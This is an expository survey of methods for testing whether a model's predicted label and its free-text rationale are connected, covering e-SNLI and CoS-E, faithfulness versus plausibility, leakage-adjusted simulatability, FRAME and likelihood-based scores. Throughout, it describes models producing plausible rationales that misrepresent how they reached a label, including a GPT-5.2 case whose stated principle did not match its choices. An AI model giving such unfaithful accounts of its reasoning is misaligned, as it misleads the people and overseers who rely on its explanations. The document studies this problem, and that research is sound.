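# Measuring whether a model's label and its free-text rationale are connected

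## Labels, free-text rationales, and what a connection between them means

Language models that classify text or answer questions can also write out reasons for their answers. Researchers call the answer the label and the reason, when the model words it freely, a free-text rationale. A model can learn to give accurate labels and sensible rationales that have little connection inside the model, so a rationale may not describe how the model reached the label, though readers tend to assume it does. Since about 2020, researchers have built tests for this connection. Some check whether the rationale helps an observer predict the label, some whether both depend on the same input words, and others whether changing one changes the other.

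Two tasks recur in this work. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). For example, one premise describes a child laughing in a yellow plastic safety swing while a dark-haired woman stands behind her, and the hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing." The correct label is neutral, and the human-written rationale is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." In commonsense question answering, one example asks "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" and gives the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The correct answer is "have fun", and the rationale is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

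A highlight, or extractive rationale, is an older kind of explanation that marks the input words supporting the label. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) uses these same two examples to show the limits of highlighting. One can mark "hamburger with friends", but the reason for the answer is that such meals are usually enjoyable, which the question doesn't state. In the swing pair, one can mark "woman" and "mother", but this leaves out the key point that a woman standing behind a child need not be her mother. Highlighting works worst for neutral pairs, because their label depends on something the premise doesn't settle. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of explanation datasets, concludes that highlighting cannot justify neutral pairs at all and that only free text can.

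### The two datasets

The swing pair comes from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), for which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk explained the labels in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, a set of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each worker saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, highlighted the words that seemed essential, and then wrote an explanation that had to reuse at least half of them. The instructions asked for explanations that make sense on their own, so "Anyone can knit, not just women" was acceptable and "It cannot be inferred they are women" was not. The researchers collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each pair in the validation and test sets. A filter flagged 11% of the explanations as empty templates, along the lines of "just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", and workers redid them. When the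 researchers graded 1,000 explanations by hand, they found an error rate of 9.62%. The rate was nearly 20% for entailment, where the hypothesis often just repeats part of the premise and leaves little to explain.

*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E, which adds explanations to CommonsenseQA, the source of the hamburger question. Version 1.0 has three options per question, with 7,610 training and 950 validation questions; version 1.11 has five options, with 9,741 and 1,221. For each question, one worker, again shown the correct answer, highlighted words and wrote a short explanation of at least four words. In version 1.0, 58% of the explanations contain the correct answer, which matters for any test of whether a rationale helps someone guess the label.

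Explanation quality is a problem in CoS-E version 1.11. The sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" appears as the explanation for 529 different questions, and Wiegreffe and Marasović suspect a single annotator wrote it. In *WT5?!* (2020), Narang, Roberts and colleagues found a question with the answer "cooties" and the explanation "american horror comedy film directed". They also showed raters 100 human explanations from each dataset and asked whether each supported its label. A majority said yes for 78% in e-SNLI but only 16% in CoS-E. A later project, ECQA, collected new explanations for the version 1.11 questions, and *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) cites evidence that people prefer them.

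In both datasets, workers explained labels they had been given. Their explanations record why a person finds the correct answer correct and do not describe any model's decision.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and sufficiency

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that evaluations of explanations often mix up. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it represents the process by which the model reached its prediction. In their example, a judge reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in the forecast, and this may be the worst outcome. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot rate faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone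 who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also argue for measuring faithfulness by degree, because every explanation simplifies and a yes-or-no standard would therefore let someone eventually find a counterexample to any method.

Sufficiency is narrower. A rationale is sufficient if it is enough, without the rest of the input, to arrive at the label. For highlights, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, made this measurable by giving the model only the highlighted words and checking how much of its confidence in the predicted class survives. A companion measure, comprehensiveness, deletes the highlighted words instead:

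comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x \ r)_j

Here m(x)_j is the probability the model assigns to its predicted class j on the full input x, and x \ r is the input with the highlight r removed. A large difference means the deleted words influenced the prediction. Both measures require the highlight to be part of the input, so they don't work for a free-text rationale such as "woman does not imply mother", which can't be deleted from a premise that doesn't contain it.

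For free text, sufficiency has to mean that a second reader or model can recover the label from the rationale alone. e-SNLI more or less requires this through its rule that explanations be self-contained. A classifier that Camburu and colleagues trained on the explanations alone recovered the label for 96.83% of test pairs. The hamburger rationale, by contrast, complements a question, so a model that receives only the rationale and the three options is solving a different task from the original one. A good rationale also doesn't have to be sufficient. "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park".

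### Association in the outputs and association in the mechanism

A label and a rationale can be associated in two different ways. They are associated in the outputs if reading the rationale helps someone guess the label. They are associated in the mechanism if the computations that produce them share causes inside the model.

A rationale can be strongly associated with a label without reflecting what led the model to it. In a made-up example, the premise says that a man is kneading dough, and the hypothesis says that the man is sleeping. A model outputs "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains the word "sleeping". It then generates a rationale conditioned on that label, "A man cannot knead dough while he sleeps." Anybody could guess the label from that sentence, so the association in the outputs is about as strong as it can be. If an experimenter replaced the written label with "neutral",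 the rationale would probably change to match. But the first computation passed only the label to the second, so the rationale justifies the label without drawing on what led to it.

The shortcut in this example is realistic. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier that received only the hypothesis, and so could not compare the two sentences, reached 67% accuracy on SNLI. Words such as "sleeping" and "nobody" occur mostly in contradictions in that dataset. Camburu and colleagues hoped that explanations would be harder to fake, and tested this by training models on hypotheses alone. On the first 100 test examples, the models produced 66 correct labels but only 6.83 correct explanations, counting partial credit. This is only slightly reassuring, because the explanation generator in that experiment had no access to the premise either. In an ordinary model, the generator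 does have access to it, and can write a good comparison of the two sentences even when the label came from a single word.

### Ways of producing the pair

How much the rationale can draw on the process behind the label depends in part on how the system is put together. With x for the input, y for the label and r for the rationale, the probability of the pair splits in two ways:

p(y, r | x) = p(y | x) · p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

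The two products are equal for any one joint distribution, so the algebra gives no reason to prefer either order. In practice, the orders differ in which of these conditional probabilities the network computes directly and in what text already exists when it computes them.

In the first product, the label comes before the rationale. In one such model, by Camburu and colleagues, a classifier picks the label and a separate decoder then writes the rationale, starting from the label as its first word. The text of the rationale cannot have influenced the label, because it is written afterwards. The label and rationale may still draw on the same internal features of the sentences, since one encoder feeds both the classifier and the decoder.

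The second product puts the rationale first. Rajani and colleagues fine-tuned one language model (GPT) to write an explanation from the question and its options, then gave all three to a second model (BERT), which chose the answer. The explanation can now influence the label, but it might not, because the second model also receives the question and could choose an answer without using the explanation.

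A stricter arrangement takes the input away from the label model:

p(r | x) · p(y | r)

In this pipeline, the label model gets all its information about the input from the rationale, except that for multiple-choice questions it also receives the options. People sometimes call such systems faithful by construction, which is a fair description of the second step but fits the first less well. As Wiegreffe and colleagues point out, the model that writes the rationale must already have implicitly chosen a label to justify, and the rationale does not show how it made that choice.

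Rajani and colleagues also named two modes of generating a rationale: reasoning, in which the model sees only the input, and rationalizing, in which it also sees a label. Their reasoning prompt gives the question and options and ends with "commonsense says", while the rationalizing prompt also gives the answer and ends with "because". In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built four systems by combining each mode with either separate models in series or one model trained on both labeling and rationale generation.

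One of the four shows that rationalizing does not require a label that is already final. It writes a rationale for every answer option, each conditioned on that option, and then scores each option a_i from an input s_i that contains the question and the rationale for a_i:

p(a_i | A, S) = p(a_i | s_i) / Σ_j p(a_j | s_j)

where A is the set of options and S the set of inputs. Every option gets its advocate, and the comparison comes afterwards.

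Wiegreffe and colleagues give an argument for letting the rationale depend on the label. They imagine training a model to write rationales for OntoNotes, a text collection with several layers of annotation, including word senses and which expressions refer to the same thing. A model that received only the text, with no hint of the task, would write the same rationale for every layer. In their experiments, rationales from a model that also produced the label indicated the correct label better than rationales from a pipeline.

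The choice between shared and separate parameters cuts across all this. In the multi-task systems of Hase and colleagues, one network learns to minimize a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α · L_task + (1 − α) · L_LM

L_task measures errors on the label and L_LM measures errors on the words of the explanation. Tuning for accuracy gave α = 0.5. A word at the front of the input determines which of the two the network produces. A self-rationalizing model instead writes the label and rationale as one continuous output. Wiegreffe and colleagues used 220 million parameters for their self-rationalizing model and twice that for the pipeline. Sharing weights makes it possible for the label and rationale to have shared causes but does not ensure it. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a large network could learn both tasks well without using the same information for both.

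### What the training objective asks for

The self-rationalizing models in the early tests are versions of T5, a Google model that handles every task by turning one text into another. Narang and colleagues fine-tuned it to give reasons and named the result WT5, for "Why, T5?". When the word "explain" precedes the input, the target output is the label, followed by the word "explanation:" and the rationale. For a film review that complains about the acting, the target is "negative explanation: the acting was terrible".

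Training then maximizes the conditional likelihood of the human-written target. For a human label y* and a human rationale with words r*_1, …, r*_n, it adjusts the network's weights θ to raise

log p_θ(y* | x) + Σ_i log p_θ(r*_i | x, y*, r*_1, …, r*_{i−1})

Every term in the loss rewards the network for assigning high probability to something a person wrote, and none measures how the network produced the label. Two networks that assign the same probabilities therefore have the same loss, even if one compares the premise with the hypothesis and the other relies on the word "sleeping". The second term also uses the human label, so the network learns to continue from the correct label whether or not it would have predicted it.

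The training objective does not require the rationale to report the model's own reasons, but the rationale could still be faithful. Reusing the features behind the label may well be the easiest way to predict the crowdworkers' words, and if so, training could teach the model to do that.

High ratings for rationales also don't show that they are connected to the labels, because the ratings measure plausibility. Raters judged that explanations from the largest WT5 model, with 11 billion parameters, supported the predicted label in 90% of e-SNLI cases, compared with 78% for human explanations. When trained with only 100 human explanations, the same model still beat the previous best e-SNLI score for overlap with the human wording. Presumably it had acquired most of this skill in pretraining, and 100 examples were enough to elicit it.

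In their conclusion, Narang and colleagues call the gain in interpretability surface-level and warn that the model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation" instead of giving a true account of what caused its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg had already concluded that explanation generators trained on human explanations favor plausibility, with no guarantee of faithfulness. Cleaner data would not help much, because annotators don't know the model's reasons. The problem is sometimes visible in the explanations themselves. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) notes that a model can generate "There is a dog in the image" and also the opposite about the same image. Either such explanations misdescribe the decision process or the process is flawed.

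### Why association is necessary and why it is not enough

Starting from the warning in *WT5?!*, Wiegreffe and colleagues asked whether label and rationale are connected inside the model at all, a more modest question than whether the rationale is faithful. A faithful rationale describes the process that produced the label, so it must depend on that process in some way. If the model would have written the same rationale however it computed the label, the rationale could be correct only by luck. A stock sentence might happen to be true of a very simple model, but the model would hardly be explaining itself. A clear finding of no association is therefore strong evidence against faithfulness.

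Association is necessary for faithfulness but does not guarantee it. Suppose that, in the example of the man kneading dough, the word "sleeping" sets off an internal signal that produces both the label and the rationale, so the rationale no longer depends on the finished label. Removing the word from the hypothesis changes both, and a reader can still infer the label from the rationale, so the pair has both kinds of association. Yet the rationale, "A man cannot knead dough while he sleeps", implies that the model reached its label by comparing the hypothesis with the premise, which it did not do. It would still answer "contradiction" even with a premise in which the man is asleep in bed.

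## Testing whether the rationale helps an observer predict the label

Simulatability measures association in the outputs by how much the rationale raises an observer's accuracy in guessing the label:

simulatability = Acc(ŷ | x, r) − Acc(ŷ | x)

Here x is the input, r is the rationale and ŷ is the label the model chose. The observer, or simulator, can be a person or another model. If a simulator correctly guesses 72% of a model's labels from the inputs alone and 86% when it also has the rationales, simulatability is 14 percentage points.

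The simulator must predict the model's own label, even a wrong one, because the rationale is supposed to explain that label. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers B when the correct answer is A. A score based on word overlap with a human rationale would be higher for a rationale that supports A, even though that rationale contradicts the model's answer.

Subtracting the second accuracy accounts for labels that are easy to guess without the rationale. But a rationale can still score well by restating the label. "The answer is have fun" would bring almost any simulator's accuracy close to 100% without giving a reason for the answer.

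### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues designed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to deal with such giveaways. They first fine-tune a simulator, a separate copy of T5-Base, to predict the task model's labels from the input and rationale together. In some training examples they randomly delete the whole input or the whole rationale, so that the simulator also learns to predict from either one alone. Without this dropout, simulators relied too heavily on the rationales and predicted labels from the input alone less accurately than models trained only on inputs. The input-only baseline would then be too low, making rationales look more helpful than they are.

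At test time, the simulator predicts each label from the input and rationale, from the input alone, and from the rationale alone. If it is right from the rationale alone, the rationale counts as leaking (k = 1), and otherwise as non-leaking (k = 0). The next step is to average the effect of the rationale within each group:

LAS_k = (1/n_k) · Σ_{i: k_i = k} ( 1[ŷ_i | x_i, r_i] − 1[ŷ_i | x_i] )

The indicator 1[…] equals 1 when the simulator's prediction is correct and 0 when it isn't, and n_k is the size of the group. LAS is the plain average of the two groups:

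LAS = ½ · (LAS_0 + LAS_1)

For a single example, the difference is 1 if the simulator guesses the label correctly only with the rationale, −1 if it does so only without the rationale, and 0 otherwise. One human explanation in CoS-E scores −1. For the question "When are people buying products more?", whose answer is "economic boom", the explanation is "being able to use", which copies a wrong option.

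Suppose that the 14-point gain above came from 100 cases, of which 80 leak:

| Group | Cases | Correct with rationale | Correct without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 78 | 60 | +22.5 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 8 | 12 | −20 points |
| All | 100 | 86 | 72 | +14 points |

LAS is (22.5 − 20) / 2 = 1.25. The rationales look useful overall, but those that don't give the label away lower the observer's accuracy about as much as the others raise it.

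Equal weighting keeps the larger group from dominating, but it makes the score depend heavily on the few cases in the smaller group. In the example, one more correct prediction in the non-leaking group would raise the overall gain by 1 point and LAS by 2.5. The groups are more uneven in real data. According to the T5 simulator, human rationales leak about 85% of the time on CoS-E and about 97% on e-SNLI, so about 300 of the 9,824 e-SNLI test pairs determine half of the score. Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a fault, since good explanations usually leak. For example, "A man cannot knead dough while he sleeps" leaks the label "contradiction" because it gives a clear reason for it.

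The leakage test is also imprecise. With three options, a blind guess is right a third of the time, so some uninformative rationales end up in the leaking group by chance. On CoS-E, tuning gave zero weight to training on rationales alone, so leakage was tested there on a kind of input the simulator had never been trained on. However, Hase and colleagues found that replacing the two groups with up to 100 finer levels of leakage typically changed LAS by less than a point.

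A deeper problem is that sorting by leakage does not remove its effect from the leaking group. That group's score still compares the simulator's predictions with and without the rationale, so a rationale that only restates the label gets full credit whenever the simulator would otherwise have guessed wrong. Averaging the two groups confines this credit to the leaking half of the score.

LAS also depends on the choice of simulator. With T5 as the simulator and human labels as the target, human rationales had a LAS of 4.31 on e-SNLI and 14.73 on CoS-E. When RoBERTa-Large, another pretrained language model, replaced T5, the e-SNLI score fell to −1.09, with a confidence interval that includes zero. LAS is therefore better suited to comparing sources of rationales under one simulator than to grading any of them in absolute terms. Hase and colleagues compared their four systems this way, and the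 rationalizing ones scored higher.

### Checking the simulator against people

To test whether T5 is a fair substitute for a human reader, three of the researchers predicted the labels themselves for 600 examples. They gave 1,800 responses, one for each example under each of three conditions that varied the available information, and nobody saw the same example twice. Their judgments of leakage matched T5's for 468 of the 600 examples, and the rank correlation was 0.53. In most of the disagreements, a person could guess the label from the rationale and T5 could not.

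The rank correlation between example-level LAS for T5 and for the human reader was only 0.29, which Hase and colleagues call moderate. The rationale helped T5 in 159 examples, but it helped the human reader in only 50 of those and made no difference in most of the rest. This correlation is too weak to support conclusions about a single rationale, though an average over thousands of examples may still be informative. Hase and colleagues also found that people were better at simulating people and models at simulating models, by about 13 points on average.

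A second study asked crowdworkers to rate explanations from 1 to 5 on whether they showed why someone had picked an answer. The ratings did not follow LAS. The best predictor of a rating was whether T5 could guess the label from the explanation alone, even though the instructions asked for low ratings when an explanation only repeated the answer. Explanations that leaked the label in this way scored only slightly higher, 2.58 against 2.44 on CoS-E and 3.21 against 3.02 on e-SNLI, but this suggests that people give some credit for leakage when they think they are judging reasons.

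### Training rationales to score well

If LAS measures something desirable, a model could be trained to produce it. Hase and colleagues set this up as a game between the task model, which writes rationales, and a simulator, which learns alongside it. The task model keeps its usual training on labels and human explanations and also receives a reward for each rationale:

reward = α · p(ŷ | x, r) − (1 − α) · p(ŷ | r)

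The first term rewards rationales that help the simulator when it also has the input, and the second penalizes those that reveal the label by themselves. Gradients can't pass through the discrete step of choosing words, so the researchers tried two workarounds. One replaces the choice with a smooth approximation when computing gradients (and uses the logarithms of these probabilities), and the other is REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

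The results were modest. The smooth approximation reduced leakage in one CoS-E system from 85.58% to 75.21%, but only one of its four changes in LAS was statistically significant, a rise from −15.83 to −10.08 on e-SNLI. Retraining the original system without the game, using two other random seeds, gave LAS values of −5.55 and −4.66, so the gain is smaller than the variation between runs. Training with REINFORCE was unstable.

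The weight α may be part of the reason, because it left a fairly small incentive to stop restating the label. It was tuned to 0.8 or 0.9. At 0.8, a rationale that restates the label and makes the simulator certain of it scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With three possible labels, an ideal rationale, which makes the simulator certain when it also sees the input but leaves it at chance when it doesn't, scores about 0.73.

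### Predicting the correct label instead

Wiegreffe and colleagues use a variant that they call rationale quality, in which the simulator predicts the correct label y* instead of the model's own:

rationale quality = Acc(y* | x, r) − Acc(y* | x)

They did this because some of their experiments add so much noise that the model's output breaks down, leaving no usable label to simulate. They scored over 250,000 examples automatically. On a sample of 60 from e-SNLI and CoS-E 1.11, the score matched one researcher's judgment 82.5% of the time.

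The change loses part of what simulatability was meant to measure. Suppose a model answers the hamburger question with "tasty" and explains, "Hamburgers taste good." This rationale fits the model's choice and would raise simulatability, because it helps an observer guess that choice. But it would lower rationale quality, because it misleads an observer who is trying to guess the correct answer, "have fun".

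Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low rationale quality score can come from either poor rationales or wrong labels, and that the metric doesn't show which. On CoS-E 1.0, human rationales scored 21.26 and the self-rationalizing model's scored −6.21. The model's labels were only 64.84% accurate, so if its rationales matched its labels, about a third of them supported a wrong answer. Its negative score may therefore mean only that the model makes mistakes, whereas a negative score on ordinary simulatability would suggest that rationales contradict the labels they accompany.

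### Testing the metrics themselves

These metrics are all hard to check because nobody knows the true score of an ordinary rationale. In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) address this by using the predicted label itself as a rationale, since they can reason about its score. Nothing could be more consistent with a label than the same label, so they call this the reference rationale and base three axioms on it.

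1. A good metric gives the reference rationale a higher score than any other. The test compares it with the model's rationale, the human rationale and the correct label.
2. The score barely changes when the reference rationale is reworded, and changes a lot when its meaning changes.
3. The reference rationale's score stays about the same however accurate the task model is. The tests vary the amount of training data, the share of wrong training labels and the size of the model, and also compare correct with incorrect predictions.

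Chan and colleagues applied the axioms to four metrics based on simulatability. One uses the task model as its own simulator, which is a poor choice because the model already predicts its own labels perfectly from the input, so a rationale can't improve its predictions. Two use separate pretrained simulators, one trained on correct labels, as in the rationale-quality score, and the other on the task model's labels, much as in LAS. The fourth, their own proposal, also uses a simulator trained on the task model's labels, but starts it from random weights.

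None of the first three met all the axioms. On e-SNLI, the reference rationale scored 9.10 with the pretrained simulator trained on the model's labels, against 54.77 without pretraining. Presumably the pretrained simulator could already predict most labels from the sentence pairs. Its score for the reference rationale also differed by 33 points between the task model's correct and incorrect predictions, while the gap without pretraining was under 2 points. A pretrained simulator tends to predict the correct label, so a rationale appears to help it more when the task model is wrong.

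The simulator without pretraining beat the strongest alternative on each dataset by an average of 41.7% on the first axiom and 42.9% on the third. The scores were rescaled to the range of the four competing metrics, so these percentages would change with a different set of competitors. The new metric was weaker on the second axiom. Changing the meaning of the reference rationale moved its score by about 26 points on both versions of CoS-E, while the score from the metric trained on correct labels moved by more than 80.

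A small study extended the first axiom to people. Five annotators acted as simulators for 50 CoS-E questions, once in plain English and once with every letter replaced by the next one in the alphabet. The cipher was meant to keep annotators from using their knowledge of English, so that they would resemble a simulator without pretraining. The reference rationale scored 71.6 in cipher and 51.6 in English, and the average improvement across the study's two measures was 47.7%. But an annotator who can't read a question can still find the option that matches the rationale letter for letter. The study shows that removing prior knowledge makes copying easier to detect, but it provides little evidence about whether a metric can recognize a good reason.

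### Should a restated label score highest?

FRAME and LAS conflict over rationales that only restate the label. Under FRAME's first axiom, a metric is defective if it scores any rationale above the restated label, whereas LAS treats the restated label as the trivial solution. If a system always restated its labels, every case would leak, so the non-leaking group would be empty and LAS would be undefined, while plain simulatability would reach its maximum.

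The conflict eases once the purposes of FRAME and LAS are separated. FRAME checks whether a metric can detect that a text carries information about the label, so a restated label, which is known to carry that information, is a sensible test case. LAS is for judging whether a rationale offers an observer anything beyond the label. If a metric fails FRAME's first axiom, its low scores are hard to interpret, because it might miss even a rationale that states the label outright. A metric that passes could still give a high score entirely because of restatement, which the leakage groups help to check for.

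Chan and colleagues accept that the reference rationale reveals very little about how a model reasons, and conclude that evaluation should move beyond this kind of consistency. They also point out that the simulator must be a different model from the one it simulates, so using it to judge faithfulness assumes that the two models reason alike. LAS depends on the same assumption.

### Predicting the answer to a different question

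Newer work changes what the observer has to predict. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees a question, the model's answer and perhaps its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a related question. An explanation that only restates the first answer is less useful here, because that answer is seldom enough to predict the second.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used this method to compare rationales with attributions, which score parts of the input by their influence on the answer. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset in which several questions share a passage and some have no answer. Three models answered both questions in each pair, and the judge, GPT-5-mini, predicted the second answer with and without an explanation of the first. For the attributions, MExGen perturbed the passage to find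 the most influential sentence and word, and a fixed template turned them into statements such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table gives the percentage-point gains in exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
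| That sentence and its most influential word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attributions rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped the observer most. Ordinary rationales written after the answer helped much less than a quoted sentence. The choice of sentence mattered, since quoting a random sentence gained only 4.5 points for Llama.

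Other results call for caution. Adding one word to the same sentence nearly halved the gain for Llama, which suggests that the judge was influenced by more than the evidence it received. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the sentence's gain for Llama fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while step-by-step reasoning still produced a gain of 17.9. Hong and Roth also trained a smaller model to imitate each model's answers, with or without its explanations as extra training data. Step-by-step reasoning improved the imitation of Llama by 15.3 points and of Mistral by 3.3, but the sentence template had almost no effect for either.

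The judge may also have lacked the passage. The protocol gives the predictor the full input, but the prompts printed in the paper contain only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, an explanation could help just by supplying facts from the passage. In one case, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the model's reasoning includes the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. With that reasoning, the judge changes its prediction from an invented date to the correct one, that the model will decline to answer. Supplying facts can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the rewritten attributions conveyed much the same facts and barely helped.

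Swapping explanations between models better shows how much an explanation reveals about the model that wrote it. When Hong and Roth gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another's answers, the gains were still between 16 and 23 points. Each model's own reasoning helped most, but by only 0.4 to 5 points, so most of the benefit came from information about the task.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a similar swap on cases short enough for the predictor to see in full. Most were descriptions of people, such as patients who may have heart disease, and each differed from its counterpart in at most two features. To compare models whose answers are easy and hard to guess, they divided the gain by the room for improvement:

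normalized gain = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without)

In the earlier example, this gives 14 / 28, or 50%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer reduced the gain by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. This drop was consistent across model families, so the explanations seem to carry some information specific to the model, but any competent explanation of the same answer provides most of the help.

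Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the genders were swapped.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) also trains a model against a simulator, rewarding step-by-step reasoning that lets the simulator predict the model's answer to a changed input. The simulator's accuracy rose by 35 points when the change removed a planted cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, but by only 2 points on more general variations of the question. The large gain is for a narrow skill, because the training examples included reasoning rewritten to state that the cue had influenced the answer.

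The positive results may not carry over to other tasks. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five simulators, which ranged from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. After further training, the models' explanations helped the weak simulators and hurt the strong ones. These explanations included confident, specific claims about what would change the models' behavior that were often wrong.

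## Measuring the connection by conditional likelihood

Accuracy records only whether a simulator's best guess is right. Suppose a rationale raises the simulator's probability for the model's label from 0.55 to 0.95. The guess was already right, so simulatability for this example is zero, as it would be for a rationale that changed nothing. A score based on likelihood compares the probabilities themselves:

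score = log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x)

The score is positive if the rationale r makes the label y more probable and negative if it makes y less probable. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and the rationale above scores log(0.95 / 0.55) = 0.55 nats.

The finer scale helps because accuracy-based scores for single examples are often zero. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) scored 250 rationales that GPT-3 wrote for commonsense questions. LAS was zero for 56% of them, and rationale quality was zero for 60%. A zero could mean that the rationale failed to support the label, or that the simulator could guess the label without it.

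### Reversing the direction with Bayes' rule

The score requires a prediction of the label from the rationale, which a label-first model never makes. Bayes' rule gets around this. In any single joint distribution over labels and rationales,

p(y | x, r) = p(y | x) · p(r | x, y) / p(r | x)

Dividing both sides by p(y | x) and taking logarithms gives

log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x) = log p(r | x, y) − log p(r | x)

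So the amount by which the rationale raises the label's log-probability equals the amount by which the label raises the rationale's. The last term averages over all the labels the model might have chosen:

p(r | x) = Σ_y′ p(y′ | x) · p(r | x, y′)

A label-first model provides every quantity on the right-hand side. An experimenter keeps the rationale fixed, puts each possible label in front of it in turn, and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to the rationale's words.

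Suppose a question has two labels, A and B, with p(A | x) = 0.6, and the rationale is four times as likely after A as after B. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) sets out the odds form of Bayes' rule for evidence in general, in which the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. Here the new odds are (0.6 / 0.4) × 4 = 6, so the probability of A is 6/7, or 0.857, and the score is log(0.857 / 0.6) = 0.357 nats.

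The score also can't exceed −log p(y | x), which is 0.511 nats in this example, because no probability exceeds 1. If the model had started at p(A | x) = 0.99, the same rationale would have scored only 0.008. A low score may just mean that the model was already confident. The log of the likelihood ratio, here log 4 = 1.386, doesn't depend on the starting confidence, so it is useful to report alongside the score.

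The identity is exact only within one joint distribution. An experimenter could also put the rationale first and ask the same language model for the label, but the probabilities from the two prompts need not obey Bayes' rule, so comparing them tests the model's consistency. Another weakness is that the score depends on the likelihood of a rationale after a wrong label. Self-rationalizing models learn to write rationales after correct labels, so this likelihood is an extrapolation.

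Even when the calculation is sound, a high score shows only that the rationale fits its label better than the other labels. The rationale about kneading dough would score well even though a single word decided the label, and so would a rationale that only restates the label. A likelihood ratio close to 1 is more informative, because it means the model would have been about as likely to write the same text after a different label.

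### Rationale length and calibration

The log-likelihood ratio is a sum over the words of the rationale, so small differences accumulate. If every word is 5% more likely after A than after B, a 20-word rationale is 2.7 times as likely after A, and a 100-word rationale about 131 times. If the probability of A starts at 0.6, these ratios raise it to 0.80 and 0.995. This evidence might be real, or it might come from a slight, consistent error in the model's word probabilities. Dividing by the number of words makes long and short rationales easier to compare, but the result is no longer the change in the label's log-probability, and one decisive phrase counts for less in a longer text.

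The score also depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Because the score is logarithmic, it is very sensitive to changes among small probabilities. Raising the label's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 nats, though the label remains unlikely, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 adds only 0.68. An overconfident evaluator can therefore produce a few extreme scores that dominate an average.

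*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives a counterexample showing that a model can become more confident without getting closer to the correct answer. The model starts by assigning probability 0.5 to each of two answers. Its first reasoning step raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.9 half of the time and lowers it to 0.1 the other half. The model becomes more certain either way, but the log-probability of the correct answer falls by 0.51 nats on average. The probabilities are coherent, since they still average 0.5, but they are badly calibrated.

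The score also depends on which label is used. If the model samples its answer after this reasoning step, the average score for its own answer is +0.37 nats. The reasoning helps predict the model's answer but is misleading about the correct one. The same distinction separates simulatability from rationale quality.

### Information that a limited observer can use

If p were the true distribution, the average score over many examples would be the conditional mutual information between labels and rationales, the standard measure in information theory. But mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because an observer with unlimited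 computing power could decrypt them, even if nobody can actually do so.

If a model always writes the same rationale for the same question, an observer with the question and unlimited computation could work out everything the rationale would add. The conditional mutual information is therefore zero, however much the rationale would help a real reader.

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited observer with a predictive family V, a set of models that the observer may use. Each model f turns an observation, or no observation at all, into a probability distribution over labels. The family must also let the observer ignore an observation, so that extra information never forces worse predictions. The uncertainty that remains about the label Y after observing R is the lowest average loss that any model in the family can achieve:

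H_V(Y | R) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[ −log f[r](y) ]

V-information is the fall in that uncertainty, with ∅ standing for no observation:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | R)

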